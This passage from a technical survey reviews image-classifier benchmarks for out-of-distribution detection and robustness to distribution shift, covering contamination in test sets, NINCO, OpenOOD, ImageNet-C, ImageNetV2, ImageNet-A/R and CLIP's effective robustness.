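| Species | 57.0% | Fungi, mushroom |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), easy and hard | 53.4% and 41.6% | Rainbow lorikeet, lorikeet |
| COOD | 38.2% | Orange tree, orange |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | King vulture, vulture |
| 360 classes from an earlier ImageNet | 26.9% | Organ pipe, organ |
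| Textures | 25.6% | Honeycombed, honeycomb |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | Pickle, cucumber |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | |

Bendale and Boult used these 360 classes to test OpenMax in 2015, so some of the images it was counted as failing to reject probably showed classes it had been trained on.

Only some overlaps with ImageNet can be found from the labels. Plates and zebras are both ImageNet classes, but photographs of table knives often include a plate, and the "striped" pictures in Textures often show a zebra. The share of images counted as contaminated depends on the strict rule about backgrounds. A user who cares only about the main subject of a picture would count fewer.

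Contamination prevents a perfect score. A detector that treated the contaminated Places images like any other known images would accept 95% of them at the threshold used for FPR95. Its FPR95 on Places would then be about 57%, even if it rejected every other Places image.

The test also penalises better networks. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer (ViT), a newer kind of image network, recognised a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet class. It did so with high confidence, so the test counted an error. An older network, ResNet-50, recognised nothing and got credit for rejecting the picture. In another photograph, the transformer recognised oranges behind a flying fox, while ResNet-50 got credit for labelling the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

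Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the contaminated images and retested two detectors on a vision transformer. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for the softmax baseline and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Cleaning widened the gap between the detectors without reversing their order. With one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that contained a known object.

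### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to replace the faulty sets. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and dropped any that were ambiguous. They also excluded classes that fit only part of an ImageNet definition. For example, they left out the Sumatran orangutan because the ImageNet class lists both "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species. Because nobody can remember all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they displayed a transformer's top five predictions beside each image. This may have made them more likely to miss objects that the transformer also missed.

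On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance with a transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet had the lowest average FPR95 of any combination of method and network, but it often did worse with other networks. Only a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance and scores based on the angle between feature vectors beat the softmax baseline fairly consistently.

The averages do not show the large differences between classes. The best combination accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often take for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. The photographs contain enough information to recognise the seals, since a transformer trained with "fur seal" as one of its classes identified 92% of them.

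A detector can do well on average on photographs and still fail on much simpler images. Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests" made of simple artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey frames, which a camera might produce if it broke or something covered the lens. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM, a score that combines features with logits, each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On one modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey frame.

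### Near and far, new classes and changed appearance

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets into near and far. Near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets include handwritten digits, textures and scenes.

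The split between near-OOD and far-OOD test sets is less principled for ImageNet. Its classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not easily say which subjects are near to them, so they grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did. The finding that near-OOD detection is harder than far-OOD detection on ImageNet therefore follows from how they grouped the sets.

The near-OOD group in *OpenOOD v1.5* consists of NINCO and SSB-hard, and 41.6% of the SSB-hard images in Bitterwolf and colleagues' sample were contaminated with known classes. An ideal detector would score these images like other images of known classes, so it would rank them correctly against in-distribution images only half the time. This limits its AUROC to about 79% on SSB-hard and about 90% on average for the near-OOD group. The best near-OOD result in *OpenOOD v1.5*, 82.2%, is about 8 points below that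 average limit.

The near and far groups also mix two kinds of change. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car's vision system that has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle, as a new class, is then a semantic shift, and a car at night is what detection papers loosely call a covariate shift. The team tested the two separately. They used the classes in SSB for semantic shift, and ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs of known classes) and ImageNet-R (drawings and other artistic renditions of known classes) for covariate shift.

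The detector was a ResNet-50 with the maximum logit as its score. Its AUROC was 80.3% on the easier new classes and 75.1% on the harder ones, 67.9% on corrupted photographs and 86.7% on artistic renditions. In other words, it separated drawings of familiar objects from ordinary photographs better than it separated photographs of unfamiliar objects from them. (Contamination in SSB may account for part of that difference.)

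Wang and colleagues count a flagged drawing of a known class as a detection, but Zhang and colleagues count it as an error in their "full-spectrum" test, which treats altered pictures of known classes as in-distribution. Treating them as in-distribution lowered the softmax baseline's AUROC on ImageNet's near-OOD sets from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than ten points. MOS, a method that first sorts classes into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

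### OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets, so researchers could not say which detector was best. In some papers, researchers had even trained or tuned their methods on the out-of-distribution images used in the test.

*OpenOOD* put 35 methods into one codebase with nine benchmarks: one for anomaly detection, four for open-set recognition and four for OOD detection. Yang and colleagues held the networks and training schedule constant. For methods that needed tuning, they tried five common values and chose among them using separate validation images. They also removed overlapping images, including 1,207 from TinyImageNet that showed CIFAR-10 classes.

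The first version of OpenOOD ran each method only once. It also took the extra outliers for methods such as Outlier Exposure from the whole TinyImageNet training set, which includes some in-distribution images. Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of only 76.4% on the near sets for CIFAR-10, well below the softmax baseline's 86.9%. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues took the outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that overlap with neither the known classes nor the test sets. Outlier Exposure then scored 94.8%, the highest of any method on that test. The new set-up raised its score by 18 points, far more than the gap between most pairs of methods.

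Version 1.5 covers 40 methods, with three training runs each except on the full ImageNet. Among them, KNN scores an image by its distance from the nearest training images in the network's features. ReAct caps unusually large activations before scoring, and ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
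| Softmax baseline | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| OpenMax | 87.6% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

No method was best in every test. ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10, and it did much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a transformer. It beats the 2016 baseline by only about two points on the near sets for ImageNet. Training with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each picture into the training images, raised ASH's score by another four points to the record 82.2%. AugMix is a method from OOD generalization, meant to improve accuracy on changed data, but here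 it also helped with detection.

### Open-set detectors on the same tests

*OpenOOD* ran methods from open-set recognition and OOD detection on both fields' tests. Methods that did well on the open-set tests usually did well on the near-OOD tests too, which is to be expected because both kinds of test change the classes but keep the style of the pictures much the same.

Wang and colleagues compared combinations of training and scoring methods more closely, using six common OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and four open-set tests. The maximum logit score came from open-set recognition and the energy score from OOD detection, but the two performed almost equally with ordinary training. The maximum logit averaged 94.4% AUROC on the OOD tests and 90.3% on the open-set tests, while energy averaged 94.5% and 90.3%. ARPL+CS, a training method from open-set research, raised the maximum logit's averages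 to 95.1% and 92.3%, and Outlier Exposure raised them to 98.6% and 93.6%.

Outlier Exposure lost its lead on larger datasets. With outliers from Places, the AUROC rose slightly on the easier new ImageNet classes, from 80.3% to 82.4%, but fell on unseen bird species, from 88.3% to 79.2%. Outliers from a large collection of web photographs lowered both scores, to 79.4% and 75.2%. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations and found that the training outliers closely resembled the outside test images on the small benchmarks but not on the large ones. Much of the method's success on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from a lucky match between the training outliers and the test images.

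### Whether the scores measure the right thing

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (July 2025) argued that using better datasets to remove artefacts and contamination would not be enough, because the usual scores do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature distances measure whether an input gives the network unusual features. Uncertainty scores, such as the maximum softmax probability, measure how unsure the network is about which known class to choose.

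Li and colleagues object to feature distances because a classifier may not learn the features needed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. A network trained to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they trained such a network on those three CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

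Li and colleagues tested how far this problem extends by giving a detector information it would never have in use. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet images and outside images, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. One outside set was ImageNet-OOD, a manually curated collection that has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but it is a limit for linear classifiers, and a detector with a curved boundary might do better.

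Useful features may also exist without the detector's designer knowing which they are. Li and colleagues reduced the features to a small number of principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and used the out-of-distribution images to choose how many. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But when they kept the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, detection of Textures and iNaturalist images got worse. Different kinds of out-of-distribution images need different features, and designers do not know which kind a deployed system will encounter.

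Uncertainty scores can be high for in-distribution images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a network's uncertainty about the label is justified. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to about 60%. Uncertainty scores can also be low for out-of-distribution images. Across 14 networks, their average FPR95 was above 60%. Li and colleagues' example of a class that these scores cannot detect at all is less convincing, because it is the "striped" class from Textures, where Bitterwolf and colleagues had found zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

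Li and colleagues also tested popular remedies:

- Outlier Exposure improved detection for most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by more than ten points.
- An extra class for "anything else" helped only with outsiders similar to those used in training. A network that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", could then reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
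- Bayesian methods measure how unsure a model is about its own parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, but unfamiliar classes do not go away.

Li and colleagues also give a reason why the likelihood from a generative model is a poor score. The probability of being an outsider depends on a ratio,

$$p(\text{OOD}\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

and a generative model of the training data estimates only the denominator, $p(x)$. In their example, known values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outside values one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 rejects values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC works out at 85.5%. If the model's mean is wrong and far below zero, it rejects the larger of any two values, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%. The worse description of the known data makes the better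 detector, but only because the outsiders happen to lie on the right.

### Detecting errors instead of origins

One reply to this critique is that a detector need not establish where an input came from if it catches answers that are likely to be wrong. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) define the aim as separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones. They follow an earlier benchmark, FD-Shifts, which treated OOD detection as part of a broader problem of detecting failures. This aim is also closer to that of the 2016 agenda.

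On this view, Li and colleagues count some reasonable results as failures. For example, a warning is reasonable when a photograph shows two known objects and the network cannot determine which label is wanted. One of their text experiments used a model trained on Multi-NLI to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Uncertainty scores classified more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI, as in-distribution. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model may well have labelled many of those examples correctly.

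Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 correctly classified only 54.4% of the ordinary and altered ImageNet pictures in the full-spectrum test. The test counts it as a mistake when a detector flags any of these pictures, but some of those flags would therefore have stopped a wrong answer.

However, the reply fails for a dog shown to a network that has no class for dogs. The network misclassifies every dog, and if it labels one as a cat with high confidence, an uncertainty score misses the error under either definition. The critique therefore still holds for new classes that resemble known ones, which are also the classes detectors miss most often on NINCO.

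### Which scores lead on which networks

In a comparison first published in November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied when each kind of score works. The comparison covers 22 scores and four training datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch in three ways, and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They repeated each combination with five random seeds.

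Six out-of-distribution datasets were sorted into near, mid and far by automatic clustering instead of human judgment. The clustering used four measures of distance in the common space where CLIP, a machine-learning model, represents pictures and text. The six include the shrunken LSUN set that *OpenOOD v1.5* had excluded because of its artefacts.

The two metrics, AURC and AUGRC, rank all answers from most to least confident. A system that answers only the top half has a coverage of 50%. AURC takes the error rate among the answers given and averages it over all levels of coverage. AUGRC instead counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including those the system declined, which keeps a few confident mistakes at low coverage from dominating the result. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

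For new classes, this changes less than it seems to. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared outside images only with known images that the network had classified correctly, so every failure in this test is an outside image. If $e$ is the share of failures, then

$$\text{AUGRC}=e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})+\tfrac{1}{2}e^2 .$$

For a given network and mixture of images, $e$ is the same for every score, so AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC. Except for the separate test for mistakes on known classes, these tests still measure how well a score separates images by origin.

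Small differences between averages may be due to chance, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores in each setting and used statistical tests to find the group they could not distinguish from the top-ranked score. The table lists the scores that appeared most consistently in these leading groups.

| What the score must detect | VGG-13, trained from scratch | Vision transformer, fine-tuned |
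|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on known classes | Softmax probability, GEN | Softmax probability, GEN |
| Near outsiders | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent leader |
| Mid outsiders | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far outsiders | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

GEN measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. CTM and NNGuide compare an image's features with those of typical or nearby training images, and fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes. The reconstruction and residual scores measure how much of an image's features lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most.

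The simplest scores, including the 2016 baseline, are still the best at detecting ordinary classification mistakes, while more elaborate scores help mainly with inputs very unlike the training data. The ranking of scores also depends on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that it correlates with how tightly the training features cluster around their class averages. They used eight such measurements from VGG-13 networks to predict a shortlist of good scores for ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score. On 47 ImageNet networks, however, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well, so no dependable rule yet exists for choosing a detector for a new network.

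### Detectors built on vision-language models

CLIP changes what counts as an out-of-distribution image. It was trained on images paired with text, and it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, without further training on those classes. Its web data probably included both sea lions and fur seals. An image is now out-of-distribution if none of the names on the user's list fits it, whether or not the training data included similar images.

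The usual detector for CLIP applies a softmax to the similarities between an image and the class names, then takes the largest probability. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is the 2016 baseline again. In their tests, it was much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier at detecting images far from the known classes, but results on images closer to those classes were mixed. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP without further training did well on their artificial unit tests but much worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on NINCO. Both results suggest that matching images to names works better for detecting images that clearly differ from the known classes than for detecting similar ones.

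A broadly pretrained model may also detect an outside class only because it learned that class during pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this for transformers pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, which includes some of the NINCO classes. Pretraining improved detection, but they saw no substantial difference between the NINCO classes included in the pretraining data and the others. The same check for CLIP would require knowing which classes appear in the web images it was trained on.

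## ImageNet-C and other altered ImageNet test sets

Testing the other goal of the 2016 agenda, staying accurate when the data change, requires labelled examples, which are expensive. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) avoided this expense by corrupting images that already had labels. A photo of a frog still shows a frog after fog is added, so its label stays correct. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C, was for years the standard measure of how well image classifiers handle changed data.

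### Noisy speech and damaged pictures before ImageNet-C

Speech researchers had long tested their systems in a similar way. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a set of noisy recordings that Hans-Günter Hirsch and David Pearce published in 2000, and a later set, Aurora-5, from 2007. Speech research paid more attention to street noise, chatter and wind than to deliberate attacks, because such noise was everywhere and nobody had solved the problem of handling it. In computer vision, "robustness" often meant resistance to adversarial images.

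A few studies of ordinary image corruption appeared in 2016 and 2017. Igor Vasiljevic and co-authors found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for others. Stephan Zheng and co-authors found that training on noisy images could make a network underfit its data. Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam found that people recognised noisy and blurred images better than networks did, even after the networks had trained on the same corruptions. Robert Geirhos and co-authors also found that training on one corruption did not carry over to others. Hossein Hosseini and co-authors made Google's commercial image recogniser fail by adding scattered noise to images.

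Earlier research groups each chose their own images and kinds of corruption, so nobody could compare their results directly. ImageNet-C offered one public test set with many kinds of corruption, fixed severity levels and a single summary score. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped this would stop researchers from reporting only the corruptions on which their method did well. They presented the benchmark as an aid to safety-critical applications, but they built on the earlier corruption research and did not cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

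### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

| Category | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption at five severities each, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. Some corruptions also vary at random, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from image to image.

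The test measures average performance over common kinds of damage. If $C$ is the set of corruptions and $c(x)$ is a damaged version of the picture $x$, the quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big],$$

the chance that the classifier $f$ still gives the right label $y$. Research on adversarial images asks instead for the accuracy under the worst small change that an attacker could find for that particular classifier.

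ImageNet-C is meant to test networks on corruptions they have not been trained on. The first version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), stated that networks should not be trained on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages this and asks researchers to declare it if they do. It also supplies four extra corruptions for tuning, such as spatter on the lens. Training on distortions that merely resemble the test corruptions is a similar problem but harder to police. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study which found that some training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because of such a resemblance.

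### Corruption error, with an example

Some corruptions hide more of a picture than others, so a plain average of error rates would depend mostly on the destructive ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each error by that of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of the classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

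$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} .$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

With Gaussian noise, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of the pictures, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, misclassifies about 70.9%, so its corruption error for this noise is 70.9/88.6, or 80%. Its corruption errors for the other 14 types range from 57% (brightness) to 89% (frosted glass), and the average over all 15 types, the mCE, is 76.7%.

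ResNet-50 is also the better classifier on undamaged pictures, with an error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. To separate the effect of the damage from this head start, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error from both sides:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)} .$$

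For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 47.0 points (from 23.9% to 70.9%) and AlexNet's by 45.1 points (from 43.5% to 88.6%). ResNet-50's relative corruption error, the ratio of these increases, is therefore 104%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. The average over all 15 corruption types, called relative mCE, is 105.0.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
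| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. On average, corruption raises AlexNet's error rate by 35 points, to about 79%, and ResNet-50's by 37 points, to about 61%. ResNet-50 does better on corrupted images because it is more accurate on images in general.

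However, this conclusion depends on counting the accuracy points each model lost. AlexNet's accuracy on clean pictures was only 56.5%, so it had fewer points to lose than ResNet-50, which scored 76.1%. AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy on damaged pictures and ResNet-50 keeps about 51%, which is a fair amount of progress. The table also shows that the stagnation did not last. DenseNet-121 is slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but better on damaged ones, and larger versions of the newer designs improved further.

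One simple remedy, training on additional copies of the ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of artworks, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Another, filtering out noise before classification, raised it to 82.1, probably because the filter also blurred details in pictures that had no noise. A companion test, ImageNet-P, has sequences in which a picture changes very slightly from frame to frame. When the change was in scale, a ResNet-18's prediction changed from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time.

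### ImageNetV2

Most of the differences a deployed classifier encounters can't be added to a photograph by a program, as fog can. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied about the mildest natural change possible by building the ImageNet test set a second time. They collected pictures of a similar period from Flickr, the original's main source, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

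Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 points lower on the new pictures than on the original set. The best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best network's accuracy on the new pictures was about the same as a five-year-old result on the original set.

The obvious suspicion was that researchers had tuned their networks to the original test set, which they had used for almost ten years. In that case the latest networks should have lost the most, since they came at the end of the longest run of tuning. They lost slightly less. The new accuracy closely followed a straight line,

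$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%,$$

so each point gained on the old set was worth a little more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the original accuracies came back almost exactly.

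They had tried to prevent such a difference by matching the new pictures to the old ones on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that a picture's label fits. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per picture, a picture with a doubtful label sometimes gets a high score by luck. The paper compares this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins but are still fair. The raw Flickr results contained more doubtful pictures than ImageNet did, so more of the lucky ones ended up in the new set.

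Engstrom and colleagues then showed each new picture, and each of a sample of the old ones, to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain about 3.6 (±1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop. ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence of fragility than it first appeared, although its main finding about the ranking of networks is unaffected.

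### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

Two further test sets use natural pictures that differ much more from ImageNet. To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and elsewhere. They discarded a picture if either of two ResNet-50s classified it correctly or gave the right class a probability above 15%, then picked clear examples by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter and 80 went into the final set, which has 7,500 pictures across all classes.

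A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A images correctly, while ordinary networks get about 90% on normal images of the same classes. The team estimated human accuracy at around 90%. The networks often made large errors, such as classifying a swimming alligator as a cliff or a fox squirrel, and many errors came from relying on the background or texture. Distorting the training images raised accuracy by at most about five percentage points, and pretraining on ten times as many labelled images brought ResNet-50 to 11.4%. Changing the network's design raised accuracy more, with one early vision transformer reaching 28.2%.

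The very low starting score is partly an effect of the selection, because the filter had removed every image that ResNet-50 could recognise. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted many networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend exactly at ResNet-50's accuracy. Weaker networks scored close to chance, while for stronger ones each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A. They concluded that filtering against one model does not necessarily make a test hard for later models.

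*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 pictures showing 200 ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons, origami, toys, tattoos and other renditions. ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude such pictures. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary pictures of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. This gap is easier to interpret than the one on ImageNet-A because the renditions were chosen without using a network.

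Jacob Steinhardt, an author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also worked on both of these test sets and on the re-analysis of ImageNetV2.

### Does practice with artificial damage help with natural changes?

With both kinds of test available, researchers could check whether networks that do well on ImageNet-C also do well under natural changes. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. Some conditions used artificial damage, including the corruptions of ImageNet-C and adversarial attacks. Seven used natural changes, including those in ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, neighbouring video frames, and ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects taken from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.

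They first had to deal with the problem that relative mCE was meant to solve. A network that is better on ordinary pictures is usually better on changed ones too, and that alone does not make it robust. Subtracting the clean accuracy, as relative mCE does, takes AlexNet's losses as the standard. Taori and colleagues instead took the standard from 78 ordinary networks. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that gives the accuracy on changed pictures to expect from a network with a given accuracy on ordinary ones, and defined effective robustness as the excess over it:

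$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ordinary pictures and $\text{acc}_2$ accuracy on the changed ones. As a rough example, the straight line of Recht and colleagues predicts 68.6% on ImageNetV2 for a network that scores 80% on ImageNet. If the network actually gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A method can raise this number by lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures, so Taori and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on the changed pictures went up at all. Networks trained against adversarial attacks failed this second check on one of the video tests. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points there, but with ResNet-50 the training cost 8.5 points of accuracy on the changed frames.

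Robustness to artificial image changes predicted robustness to natural distribution shifts poorly, and no single artificial test was a consistent predictor. Many networks had substantial effective robustness on image corruptions but none on ImageNetV2, and the correlation between the two was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

Training on much more data was the main exception, though the gains were small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Another, trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection, was 0.23 points below the curve. Training on random fractions of ImageNet changed accuracy but not effective robustness, which suggests that the variety of data matters more than the amount.

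Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed the general conclusion, which they knew from an earlier version of the paper. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. Their second example was a ResNet-50 trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment and tested on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment, a new method, distorts pictures by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. The training lowered the error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary pictures of the same classes stayed at about 8%. The two methods together also set a record on ImageNet-C, although neither uses its corruptions.

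Two of their other tests gave the opposite result. One used Google Street View pictures of shopfronts, with training pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico. Pictures from a different year or an older camera made little difference, but on French shopfronts ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the best training method lowered it only to 55.4%. The other used photographs of clothing that varied in size, viewpoint and how much of the garment was hidden. There, nothing helped by more than the improvement in ordinary performance would explain.

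The two groups disagree less than their abstracts suggest. ImageNetV2 consists of clean, ordinary photographs, so there was little reason to expect training on noise or fog to help there. When Taori and colleagues later analysed ImageNet-R, they too found that AugMix and DeepAugment gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. Training on artificially corrupted images seems to teach networks to depend less on texture and fine detail, which helps when those change. It does not teach them what unfamiliar things look like, such as a French pharmacy. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues went too far in calling ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", because their direct check covered only blur, which accounts for four of its 15 corruptions.

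### CLIP

Progress on natural changes came within a year, mostly from new data rather than the new algorithms that Taori and colleagues had expected it to need. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. They tested it on ImageNet "zero-shot", meaning without training it on ImageNet.

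The best CLIP model and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet had the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their accuracies differed widely on the altered test sets.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch (black-and-white drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

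ResNet-101 is closely related to the network used to filter ImageNet-A, which exaggerates the difference in the last row. The differences in the other rows are hard to dismiss. Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on naturally changed pictures.

Much of the advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet. They fitted a simple classifier to its features using the ImageNet training pictures, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Average accuracy on the altered test sets fell slightly, dropping 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Accuracy improved noticeably only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. The model had apparently learned something specific to ImageNet from the extra training, but Radford and colleagues said they could not explain the result with confidence.

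*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms CLIP's high effective robustness on natural changes but finds none on ImageNet-C, where CLIP did no better than its accuracy on ordinary pictures would predict.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

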